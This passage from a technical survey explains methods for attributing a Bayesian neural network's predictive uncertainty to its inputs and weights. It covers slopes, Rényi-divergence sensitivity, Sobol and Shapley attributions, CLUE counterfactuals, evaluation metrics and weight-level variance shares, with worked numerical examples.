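The choice of test points further limits the conclusions. In Depeweg's regression experiments, the test set was a random tenth of the data, so it covered the same range as the training set. The slopes therefore describe the effect of small changes to familiar inputs. Monitoring mostly concerns larger changes, such as a sensor drifting to values not seen in training. The two-input example shows how badly a slope can predict their effects.

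Depeweg writes in his thesis that there is no direct way to evaluate the quality of the results, because the method only examines the model. Comparing predicted uncertainty with actual errors provides an indirect check. On the naval dataset, which provides the best argument for the method, the predicted uncertainty was much too large compared with the actual errors.

Slopes are more useful for small, specific changes, which don't require averaging over a test set. If a sensor for $x_1$ could be off by 0.1 at $(1, 2)$, the epistemic standard deviation might be off by about 0.05, which is small compared with 0.54. If an operator can adjust $x_1$, the sign of the slope shows whether raising or lowering it would make the model more confident.

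### Differentiating the whole predictive distribution

Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences*, measure how the whole predictive distribution changes, without separating the mean from the uncertainty. They compare the distribution at $x$ with the one at a slightly different input using a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures of difference between distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero when the two inputs are the same and cannot be negative, so its first derivative at that point is always zero. They therefore take the second derivative and then its square root:

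$$R_i(x) = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} \mathcal{I}(\lambda)\, \frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial x_i}}$$

Here $\lambda$ contains the parameters of the predictive distribution, and $\mathcal{I}(\lambda)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in those parameters alters the distribution. The choice of Rényi divergence only multiplies all the results by a constant. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the formula becomes

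$$R_i(x) = \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + 2\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}$$

If the noise in the two-weight model is Gaussian, $s = \sqrt{2.29} = 1.51$ at $(1, 2)$. The slopes of $s$ are 0.17 for $x_1$ and 0.67 for $x_2$, which gives $R_1 = 1.33$ and $R_2 = 0.91$. The mean prediction is twice as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but the effect of $x_2$ on the noise reduces $R_1/R_2$ to about 1.5.

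An input can matter under this measure even if it doesn't affect the mean. Paananen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression on ten observations, where the two inputs have true coefficients of 1 and 0. The second input still has a sensitivity above zero because the predictive variance changes with it. As the amount of data grows, the uncertainty about the coefficients disappears and each sensitivity becomes proportional to the absolute value of the estimated coefficient.

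Dividing by $s$ also reduces the sensitivity wherever the model is uncertain. In the three-weight model with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the sensitivity to the constant input is

$$R_3 = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,|x_3|}{2.29 + x_3^2}$$

The measure is 0 at $x_3 = 0$, 0.43 at $x_3 = 1$ and only 0.14 at $x_3 = 10$, where the epistemic standard deviation is about 10. This drop suits the method's purpose of finding the inputs on which predictions clearly depend, because a change of 1 in the prediction means little if the prediction could be off by 10. The drop is a disadvantage for finding inputs that take the model into regions unlike its training data. The measure also combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a high value does not show which of them changed.

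Paananen and colleagues tested whether taking uncertainty into account improves the ranking of inputs. They simulated 200 observations of ten inputs, all with the same shape of effect but with strengths from 1 to 10, and repeated this 500 times for each of six shapes. In one version, the mean prediction was the true function. In the other, it became biased towards the edges of the data. The table shows how much larger the ranking error was for the ordinary average absolute derivative than for their method:

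| Shape of effect | Correct mean | Biased at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| $x^3$ | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| $x + \cos 3x$ | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| $\sin 3x$ | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| $x e^{-x}$ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| $e^{-x^2}$ | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Paananen and colleagues' method was clearly better for two of the six shapes when the mean was correct, and for four when it was biased. The biased test favours the method, however, because the simulated model was most uncertain at the edges, where it was also most wrong. Real networks often lack this property, as the low estimates of epistemic uncertainty for biased ensembles showed. Paananen and colleagues recommend the method only for models with well-calibrated uncertainty.

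The method is also harder to apply to a BNN than to the Gaussian processes in their other experiments, because it needs a formula for the predictive distribution and a BNN usually provides only samples. One could fit a Gaussian to the samples at each input and differentiate its mean and standard deviation. This would miss changes in shape that leave the mean and variance the same, such as one cluster of outcomes splitting into two.

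The limitation of changing one input at a time can be partly addressed by replacing the first derivatives of $\lambda$ with derivatives with respect to pairs of inputs. These show whether the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. On hourly bicycle rental data, a model with only the three strongest interactions found this way predicted as well as one with every possible interaction. The ordinary second derivative of the mean prediction did equally well, so the gain came from considering pairs of inputs, not from using the uncertainty.

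Paananen and colleagues also describe a version that takes a finite step from $x$ to $x'$ along one input, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between the two predictive distributions:

$$R_i(x) \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{|x'_i - x_i|}$$

They use the finite difference as an approximation and prefer the exact derivative, which requires no step size. But a large step is useful when an input is constant in the training data. The derivative at $x_3 = 0$ is zero, but a step to $x_3 = 1$ gives a difference of 0.24, because it compares the model's predictions at the training value and at a value absent from the training data.

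## How much of the uncertainty each input accounts for

A slope measures how fast the uncertainty changes near an input, but it doesn't divide the current uncertainty among the features. A doctor looking at one patient's prediction might want to know how much of its variance comes from the blood test and how much from the patient's age. In papers, "variance attribution" can mean either this or explaining why predictions differ from patient to patient. The two problems can have different answers, because predictions can vary widely between patients even when each prediction has little uncertainty.

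### Variation across a population

Sobol indices divide up the variance of an output $Y = f(X)$ when the inputs vary across a population. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan (2021), in *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge*, define a first-order index $S_i$ and a total index $S_i^T$ for each input. We can write them as

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

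where $X_{-i}$ contains all the inputs except $X_i$. For the first-order index, we fix $X_i$, average the output over the other inputs, and measure how much this average varies with $X_i$. For the total index, we fix all the other inputs and measure how much the output still varies, which includes interactions. If $Y = X_1 X_2$ and both inputs have mean zero, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, because each input matters only in combination with the other.

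In the two-weight model, the mean prediction is $2x_1 - x_2$. If the inputs vary independently with variance 1, its variance is $4 + 1 = 5$, so the indices are 0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. These values would not change if we knew the weights exactly and there were no noise. They also give little information about the uncertainty at $(1, 2)$, where most of the variance is noise that depends only on $x_2$.

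We can also use an uncertainty term as the output $Y$. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, the epistemic variance $0.25x_1^2 + 0.01x_2^2$ has an index of 0.998 for $x_1$. Epistemic uncertainty therefore differs between people almost entirely because their values of $x_1$ differ. But for a person with $x_1 = 0$, all of the epistemic uncertainty comes from $x_2$.

The definitions assume that the inputs are independent. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the prediction is 1.4, and the first-order indices are 0.86 and 0.46. They add up to more than 1 because both count the variation that the inputs share. The total index for $x_1$ is 0.54, which is less than its first-order index, although the total is supposed to include the first-order effect.

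Each draw of a BNN's weights gives a different set of indices. Changing $w_1$ by one standard deviation in either direction gives $x_1$ an index of 0.69 or 0.86 instead of 0.8. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan included this kind of model uncertainty in examples on 3D printing and lake temperatures, and found narrower ranges with neural networks than with Gaussian processes. A narrow range can be inaccurate, since many approximations to a neural network's posterior understate its uncertainty.

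### Dividing the uncertainty at one input

The usual way to divide the uncertainty of a single prediction is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a total among contributors. It works as follows:

1. Choose a baseline, a comparison input whose values stand in for absent features.
2. For each subset $S$ of the features, compute $v(S)$, the uncertainty when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.
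3. Switch the features from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each feature causes.

With $d$ features, the share of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, note that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the difference between the actual and baseline uncertainty, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature with no effect gets zero, and when two quantities are added together, each feature's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

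So far, $w_1$ and $w_2$ have had independent posteriors. Suppose that they instead have a covariance of $-0.045$, which is a correlation of $-0.9$. Negative covariances like this are common when two inputs rise together in the training data. The epistemic variance becomes

$$u(x) = 0.25x_1^2 + 0.01x_2^2 - 0.09x_1x_2$$

At $(1, 2)$ this is $0.25 + 0.04 - 0.18 = 0.11$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the uncertainty is 0 when both features are absent, 0.25 with only $x_1$ and 0.04 with only $x_2$:

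| Order | Change from $x_1$ | Change from $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| $x_2$ first | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Average (share) | 0.16 | −0.05 |

The negative share means that moving $x_2$ from 0 to 2 reduces the uncertainty, on average over the two orders. When $w_1$ is above its mean, $w_2$ is probably below its own, so the errors partly cancel in $w_1 + 2w_2$. When $x_2$ is 0, nothing cancels the error in $w_1$, and the variance is 0.25. As percentages of the total, the shares are 145% and −45%.

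Attributing the total predictive variance hides the cancellation. The noise variance of 2.0 is due entirely to $x_2$, so the shares of the total are 0.16 for $x_1$ and 1.95 for $x_2$. An engineer couldn't tell from these shares alone that $x_2$ makes the networks agree more.

The sign of a small share also depends on choices that seem minor. If we attribute the standard deviation instead of the variance, the shares are 0.32 and 0.02, both positive. The sign also depends on how the interaction is divided. The interaction here is $0.11 - 0.25 - 0.04 = -0.18$, and the Shapley value splits it equally, so each input gets $-0.09$. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) also uses a proportional version, which divides each interaction in proportion to the features' individual values. This gives shares of 0.095 and 0.015, again both positive. Whichever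 version is used, setting $x_2$ to zero raises the variance from 0.11 to 0.25, and this increase is worth reporting along with the shares.

Reporting $v(S)$ for every subset is practical only with a few features, since 40 features have about a trillion subsets. Watson and colleagues point out that the formula gives most weight to very small and very large subsets. With 40 features, a sample of just over 0.1% of the subsets covers half of the weight, but covering 90% of the weight requires more than half of the subsets.

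### Filling in the absent features

A baseline of zero is natural for standardised data, where zero is the average, but nothing requires it. We could compare the patient with a particular healthy person, or fill in the absent features with random values from the population. Suppose both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 in the population, with a Gaussian distribution and a correlation of 0.9:

| Values used for absent features | Uncertainty with both absent | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
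|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 1.00 | −0.66 | −0.23 |
| Random, ignoring the known feature | 0.18 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Random, given the known feature | 0.18 | −0.23 | 0.16 |

The model, the posterior and the input are the same in every row, but the signs in the last row are the opposite of those in the first. If we know only that $x_2 = 2$, then $x_1$ is probably near 1.8, where the epistemic variance is high, so $x_2$ gets a positive share. Learning that $x_1$ is actually 1 then reduces the uncertainty, which gives $x_1$ a negative share.

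Researchers disagree about which version is right. According to Watson and colleagues, some favour treating the features as independent, some model their joint distribution, and some add assumptions about what causes what. Watson and colleagues leave the choice to the user. In a simulation with a known answer, they found that no method of filling in features was always best, though methods that accounted for correlations usually did better when the features were correlated. This finding helps us estimate a version once we have chosen it.

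Filling in values can also create unfamiliar inputs. Ignoring the correlation produces combinations such as $(1, -2)$, which almost never occur in this population and have an epistemic variance of 0.47. The problem is worse in the earlier model, where the two inputs were always equal in training. Its epistemic variance at $(1, 1)$ is only 0.02, and with a baseline of zero each input gets a share of 0.01. Each share is the average of $+1$ and $-0.98$, because the variance rises to 1 at the half-filled inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are unlike anything in the training data. With 100 randomly sampled orders, the standard error would be about 0.10, ten times the share. Attributions of ordinary predictions have the same problem, but it is especially serious for epistemic uncertainty, which is supposed to rise on unfamiliar inputs.

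The attributions also depend on how we define the uncertainty when a feature is absent. Watson and colleagues give an example in which $X$ and $Z$ are uniform between 0 and 1, and $Y$ is Gaussian with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. An ordinary attribution of the mean prediction assigns zero to $Z$, although $Z$ alone determines the noise level. At $Z = 0.1$, the noise variance is 0.01, compared with a population average of 0.33. If we average the full model's noise variance over the absent features, the attribution is $-0.32$ for $Z$ and 0 for $X$. If we instead use the variance of $Y$ given only the known features, the attribution for $X$ becomes $-0.08$, because not knowing $X$ adds uncertainty about $Y$. The first definition is better for explaining a model's output, and the second is better for deciding which measurements to take.

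Watson and colleagues used the averaged version with entropy in their experiments. On pairs of similar handwritten digits, the upper loop of a 9 reduced epistemic uncertainty, and the odd angle and small bottom loop of an 8 increased it. When they added noise to one random feature in the test sets of four small datasets, that feature received large positive or negative shares. A monitoring system that checked only for large positive shares could therefore miss a shifted feature. The second experiment used boosted decision trees, so it is only indirect evidence about BNNs.

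### Gradients and relevance scores

Gradient methods don't require evaluating subsets of features. The simplest, Gradient × Input, multiplies the slope of the uncertainty with respect to each feature by that feature's value. In the model with correlated weights, this gives 0.32 and −0.10 at $(1, 2)$, which add up to twice the epistemic variance because the variance is quadratic in the inputs. Integrated Gradients averages each slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the change in that feature. It gives 0.16 and −0.05, the same as the Shapley values. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values always agree for quadratic functions, but not in general.

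Wang and colleagues calculate each pixel's share of the uncertainty by working backwards through each sampled network, from the uncertainty term to the class probabilities, then to the scores and finally to the pixels. They require the shares to add up to the total. This makes a map easier to read, but it is a weak check on whether the division is right, because a wrong division can have the same total. For example, a total of 0.11 could be split evenly between two inputs, at 0.055 each, even if one contributed more than the other.

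Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, start from explanations of the individual predictions. Suppose network $k$ has an explanation $e^{(k)}$ whose entries add up to its prediction. The variance of the prediction across the networks is then the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix of the explanations:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

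In the two-weight model, the explanation is $(w_1 x_1,\ w_2 x_2)$, and its covariance matrix at $(1, 2)$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.09 \\ -0.09 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries add up to 0.11, and the rows add up to the Shapley values, 0.16 and −0.05. The matrix is more informative than the shares because it directly shows how the inputs cancel each other. Bley and colleagues conclude that such second-order effects, from single features or pairs of features, dominate predictive uncertainty. The method works with any explanation that adds up to the prediction and is linear in it. One example is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a prediction among the units of each layer, working back to the inputs.

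Some methods replace disagreement between networks with a measure that is easier to divide among the inputs. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a patient's data from the features inside a single network. They multiply each input's reconstruction error by its importance to the prediction, then add up the results to get the uncertainty. For one man whom the model wrongly classified as having lung cancer, the uncertainty was 0.916, of which the input "Smoker" contributed 0.48. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer was insufficient and that doctors would need to know how much he smoked. That suggestion is sensible, but it came from the oncologist's knowledge of smoking, because the score shows only that the network reconstructed an important input badly. An input's score also can't be negative,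 so it could not represent the cancellation in the two-weight model.

### Changing an input until the model is confident

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would make the model more certain, without dividing the uncertainty into shares. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for a small change that keeps the input realistic. Their method, CLUE, uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model with an encoder that compresses an input into a short code $z$ and a decoder $\mu(z)$ that turns codes back into inputs. CLUE starts from the code for the original input $x_0$ and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

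$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(y \mid \mu(z)\big) + d\big(\mu(z), x_0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the BNN's uncertainty about the decoded input, and $d$ penalises distance from the original. $d$ is usually the sum of the absolute changes, which favours changing only a few features.

CLUE searches through codes to avoid exploiting quirks of the network. Antorán's *Interpreting Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* shows that following the gradient of the uncertainty in the original input space can greatly reduce the entropy with a tiny change to the input, much like an adversarial example. For a handwritten digit that the BNN was uncertain about, following the gradient produced a noisy-looking image that the BNN was confident about, while CLUE redrew the lower part of the digit.

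There is usually more than one way to reduce the uncertainty. In the model with correlated weights, the epistemic variance at $(1, 2)$ is 0.11. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.36 reduces it to 0.008. Raising $x_2$ to 4.5 instead reduces it to 0.048, but also makes the outcome much noisier. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore produces a varied set of changes near the original input, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarises the explanations for a group of inputs.

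To test whether the changes remove real uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues trained a separate generative model on each of five datasets and treated it as the true source of the data. This gave them the correct noise level for any input. For epistemic uncertainty, they measured how much the change reduced the BNN's error. They scored each method by how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input. CLUE was best in four of the ten comparisons, and a method that masks features and fills them in with a generative model was best in another four. Following the slope was best in one, and all three methods tied in the remaining one. CLUE's advantage was clearest on images of digits, while masking did better on a dataset with only four features.

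They also ran a user study with machine learning graduate students, ten for each method. Each question showed an example about which the BNN was uncertain and a similar one about which it was certain. The participants then had to predict whether it would be certain about a third:

| How the certain example was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| By another person | 62% |
| At random | 62% |
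| Following the uncertainty slope | 53% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the slopes were almost useless for this task. The study is better evidence for CLUE than the computational scores because it tested whether people learned something about the model. It used only two datasets, on law school performance and criminal reoffending, with at most seven features each.

The generative model can distort the explanation. If it is too small, just encoding and decoding an unusual digit smooths away its unusual parts and makes the BNN more confident. Antorán and colleagues found that the resulting explanations highlight both what made the BNN uncertain and what the generative model could not reproduce. Larger generative models reduced the problem, but a rare, genuine feature may still be hard for any generative model to reproduce.

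### Several outputs and prediction intervals

Many models predict several related quantities, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* that attributing the uncertainty of each output separately can miss a feature completely. They define three Shapley calculations, based on the entropy of each output alone, the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, and the joint entropy of all the outputs. A feature's shares from the second calculation, summed over the outputs, equal its share from the third.

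In their artificial example with four outputs, one feature changes only the correlation between the outputs. Its share is exactly zero when each output is considered alone, but it has the largest negative share in the second calculation. For two Gaussian outputs with variance 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.92 reduces the joint entropy by 1.35 bits without changing either output's own uncertainty.

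An input with a negative share of joint entropy can still make a decision riskier. The same change in correlation raises the variance of the sum of the two outputs from 2 to 3.84, so a bicycle rental company that needs to know total demand for the day would be more uncertain even though the joint entropy has fallen. For that decision, it would be better to attribute the variance of the total to the inputs. Koenen and colleagues' shares combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty unless the model separates them. *EXPOSURE* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain the uncertainty of reinforcement learning agents, does not cover epistemic uncertainty.

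Il Idrissi and colleagues divide the width of conformal prediction intervals among the inputs. These intervals don't require a Bayesian model. Conformal prediction trains any regression model on part of the data, measures its errors on the rest, and makes the interval wide enough to cover, for example, 90% of new outcomes, provided they come from the same distribution. In the simplest version, the interval has the same width for every prediction, so each input's share is also the same for every prediction. Other versions widen the interval where the errors are usually larger.

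The method trains and calibrates a new model for each subset of features, using only those features, so it never has to fill in absent features or evaluate an artificial combination of values. This requires $2^d$ models for $d$ features, or 4,096 for a bicycle rental dataset with 12 features, though sampling random orders of the features reduces the number. Each feature's share describes how useful it is to a newly trained model, which can differ from its effect on the uncertainty of an existing one. On a dataset of Facebook posts, the ranking of the features changed with the type of model and with the choice between ordinary and proportional Shapley values.

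### Testing the attributions

The studies above used different tests, so their results are hard to compare. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) propose a common set of eight metrics and apply them to a wine dataset with 11 features and to images of handwritten digits. They generated attributions with Bley and colleagues' method but kept only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so the shares in the two-weight model would be 0.25 and 0.04. They sampled networks using Monte Carlo dropout or dropconnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units.

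Conveyance metrics test whether an induced rise in uncertainty is attributed to the right features. On the wine data, Schiller and colleagues moved one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its mean and checked whether its share of the uncertainty rose in rank. Relative rank improvement is the number of places gained divided by the original rank, so moving from fifth to first scores 0.8. Another conveyance metric compares the shares with a first-order approximation of how the random masks affect the explanations.

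The table shows the results for wine with Monte Carlo dropout. IG is Integrated Gradients and G×I is Gradient × Input. SHAP here estimates Shapley values for each prediction by random sampling, and LIME fits a simple model to predictions near the input:

| Metric | Better | LRP | IG | G×I | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability (cosine) | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
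| Repeatability (ranks) | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Complexity | Lower | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Uncertainty after replacing top features | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Instability under small input changes | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Relative rank improvement | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Match to approximation (cosine) | Higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
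| Match to approximation (ranks) | Higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

On wine, LRP and the two gradient methods passed the rank test, while SHAP and LIME failed. The passing methods scored close to 0.73, the highest possible average for 11 features, so the altered feature nearly always moved to first place. A random new ranking would average −0.65, because falling from first to last scores −10 while rising from last to first scores only 0.91. SHAP scored close to this random average, and its rankings hardly correlated even between repeated runs on the same input.

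SHAP's failure here is not evidence against Watson and colleagues' method, which calculates the Shapley values of an uncertainty term directly. Schiller and colleagues instead took the variance of sampled explanations, which includes random sampling error. They expected SHAP and LIME to do badly for this reason and included them to test whether the metrics would detect their poor performance.

Most did, but the test of correctness barely distinguished the methods. It replaces the features with the largest shares and checks whether the uncertainty falls. SHAP's nearly random rankings scored only about 9% worse than the best method's. Schiller and colleagues suggest that replacing features can push an input outside the training distribution and create new uncertainty, which is the filling-in problem again. The test of stability even ranked SHAP first.

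On the digits, all the methods failed the rank test, with scores from −0.14 to −0.44. Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image, and could not tell whether the attributions were poor or the test was unsuitable for images. Replacing dropout with dropconnect made little difference to the rank test on either dataset, but on wine it brought LRP and the gradient methods closer to the approximation, with cosine similarities between 0.987 and 0.994. The two conveyance metrics were almost uncorrelated, so a method's result on one is little help in predicting its result on the other.

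Even the success on wine is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model Gradient × Input multiplies each weight by the feature's value. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 4 therefore increases its diagonal entry from 0.25 to 4, whether or not the training data contained many values near 4. The test also changes only one feature at a time, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. In the model whose inputs were always equal in training, the diagonal entries are 1 and 1 at both the familiar input $(1, 1)$ and the unfamiliar input $(1, -1)$, but the epistemic variance is 0.02 at the first and 3.98 at the second, entirely because of covariances that the diagonal leaves out.

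## How much of the uncertainty each parameter accounts for

Dividing the epistemic variance among the weights can show which of them account for most of it. An engineer might then sample those weights with a method that takes more computation, or store them more precisely. In the two-weight model, each weight multiplies one input, so a weight and its input have the same share. Most weights in a network with hidden layers multiply a mixture of inputs, so we have to calculate the weights' shares separately from the inputs' shares.

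### The first-order formula

Let $\mu$ be the posterior mean of the weights and $\Sigma$ their posterior covariance matrix. Near $\mu$, the output of the network is approximately linear in the weights:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; \mu) + g^\top (w - \mu), \qquad g = \nabla_w f(x; w)\big|_{w = \mu}$$

The first term does not vary, so the epistemic variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}_w\big(f(x; w)\big) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[g^\top (w - \mu)(w - \mu)^\top g\big] = g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

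If the weights are independent, $\Sigma$ has zeros off the diagonal and the formula becomes a sum with one term per weight:

$$g^\top \Sigma\, g = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right)^{\!2} \sigma_i^2$$

A weight's share is its term divided by the sum. The share is large only if the weight is uncertain and strongly affects the output.

In the two-weight model at $(1, 2)$, the slopes are 1 and 2, and the terms are 0.25 and 0.04, as calculated earlier. So $w_1$ accounts for 86% of the variance and $w_2$ for 14%. At $(1, 10)$ the shares are 20% and 80%, so a weight's share depends on the input. If the weights are correlated, the variance also includes a term for each pair, which is how a correlation of $-0.9$ reduced the total from 0.29 to 0.11.

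The formula is exact here because the model is linear in its weights. It is also exact for a network in which only the last layer is Bayesian. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) uses such a network and computes the variance as $\phi(x)^\top S\, \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of inputs to the last layer and $S$ is the covariance of that layer's weights. This takes one pass through the network, but the earlier layers get a share of zero because the model treats their weights as known.

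The width of a weight's posterior is a poor guide to its share of the predictive uncertainty, because the formula also includes the slope. If a weight's variance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while its slope falls from 2 to 0.7, its contribution falls from 0.40 to about 0.25. Predictions can therefore become more certain while the weights become less certain. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) reports this for graph neural networks with a Bayesian output layer. As the training set grew, the predictive uncertainty fell steadily, but the posterior for the output weights widened towards the prior. The earlier layers had learned to represent the data in directions where the uncertain weights had less effect.

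### Interactions between weights

In a network with a hidden layer, a signal passes through an incoming weight and then an outgoing one, which multiplies the two weights together. The simplest case is $f = w_1 w_2$. If the weights are independent, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1 w_2) = \mu_2^2 \sigma_1^2 + \mu_1^2 \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_1^2 \sigma_2^2$$

The first two terms are what each weight explains alone, and the last is their interaction. The first-order formula leaves out the interaction. With variances of 0.25, the results depend heavily on the means:

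| Mean of each weight | Total variance | $w_1$ alone | $w_2$ alone | Interaction | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5625 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

When both means are zero, the average output is zero whatever value we fix either weight at. Neither weight accounts for any of the uncertainty on its own, so the formula gives an uncertainty of zero.

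Under the usual prior, every weight has a mean of zero. In Foong and colleagues' network with four hidden layers, this prior gave the outputs a variance of about a million at the origin. The first-order formula gives 1, all of it from the last layer's bias. Training moves many of the means away from zero, but the means of weights that the data hardly affect can stay close to it.

Interactions also grow with depth. For a product of ten weights, each with mean 1 and variance 0.25, the total variance is $1.25^{10} - 1 = 8.31$. Each weight alone contributes 0.25, so the individual contributions add up to 2.5, or 30% of the total, and interactions account for the rest.

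A first-order Sobol index avoids one weakness of the formula because it depends on all of a weight's plausible values, not just the slope at its mean. If $f = w^2$ and $w$ has mean zero, the slope at the mean is zero, but the Sobol index of $w$ is 1. The standard method for calculating first-order and total indices takes $N(d + 2)$ runs of the network for $d$ weights and $N$ samples, or about 10.7 million runs for 10,696 weights and 1,000 samples.

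### Choosing which weights to sample

Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, use the first-order shares to make Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) cheaper. They first fit the whole network with mean-field inference. Then they average each weight's term over the $N$ training inputs:

$$S_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial w_i}\right)^{\!2}$$

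They rank the weights by this number and run HMC only on the top-ranked ones, which together account for about 90% of the sum. The other weights stay fixed at their mean-field averages.

| Problem | Parameters | Sampled with HMC | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sine waves, network with sine units | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Two sine waves, ordinary network | 141 | 79 | 56% |
| Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow) | 172,401 | 28,214 | 16% |
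| Air pressure on a cone at six times the speed of sound | 16,321 | 840 | 5% |

HMC proposes samples and accepts or rejects each one. With the same step size, it accepted 10% of its proposals on the full Burgers problem and 87% on the reduced one, and the time per sample fell from 13.9 to 6.3 seconds. On the cone problem, acceptance rose from 55% to 91% and the time per sample fell from 0.63 to 0.25 seconds. Some of this speedup came from the software, because the full networks needed a slower version of HMC to avoid infinite gradients.

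On the 141-parameter network, the reduced method came closer to full HMC than mean-field inference did. Mean-field inference overestimated uncertainty near the training data and underestimated it in the gap between them. The evidence is weaker for the two physics problems, which had no full HMC uncertainty estimates for comparison. On Burgers' equation, the mean prediction had an average error of 7.5% with the reduced method and 3.8% with mean-field inference alone.

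The ranking is informative. For Burgers' equation, Thiagarajan and colleagues got much better uncertainty estimates by sampling only the 1,279 top-ranked weights, which cover 30% of the sum, than by sampling 1,279 randomly chosen weights. But the reported uncertainty also fell as they fixed more weights, so it depends partly on the cut-off.

Fixing a weight can cause a larger error in the epistemic variance than its share indicates. In the earlier model, the two inputs were always equal in training and the weights had a correlation of $-0.99$. Mean-field inference gives both weights a variance of 0.02, so each has a share of 50% and the 90% rule keeps only one. HMC then samples that weight with the other one fixed, so its variance is only 0.02. The resulting epistemic variance is 0.02 both at the familiar input $(1, 1)$, where this is correct, and at $(1, -1)$, where the correct value is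 3.98.

An input that is constant in training causes a similar problem. In the three-weight model, $x_3$ is zero in every training example, so the slope with respect to $w_3$ is zero and $w_3$ comes last in the ranking. Once the method holds $w_3$ constant, the epistemic standard deviation at $x_3 = 1$ is 0.54 instead of 1.14. Averaging the shares over the training inputs is sensible if the goal is accurate uncertainty on similar data, but it leads the method to hold constant any weights that matter only for other inputs.

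### Sobol indices for 10,696 weights

In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) calculated a first-order Sobol index for every weight of a trained network that detects bright spots in synthetic satellite images. The variation in the weights came from simulated programming errors in analog hardware, not from a Bayesian posterior. Such hardware stores each weight as an electrical conductance, which it cannot set exactly. Portone and colleagues wanted to find out which conductances are worth programming more precisely, since greater precision takes more energy.

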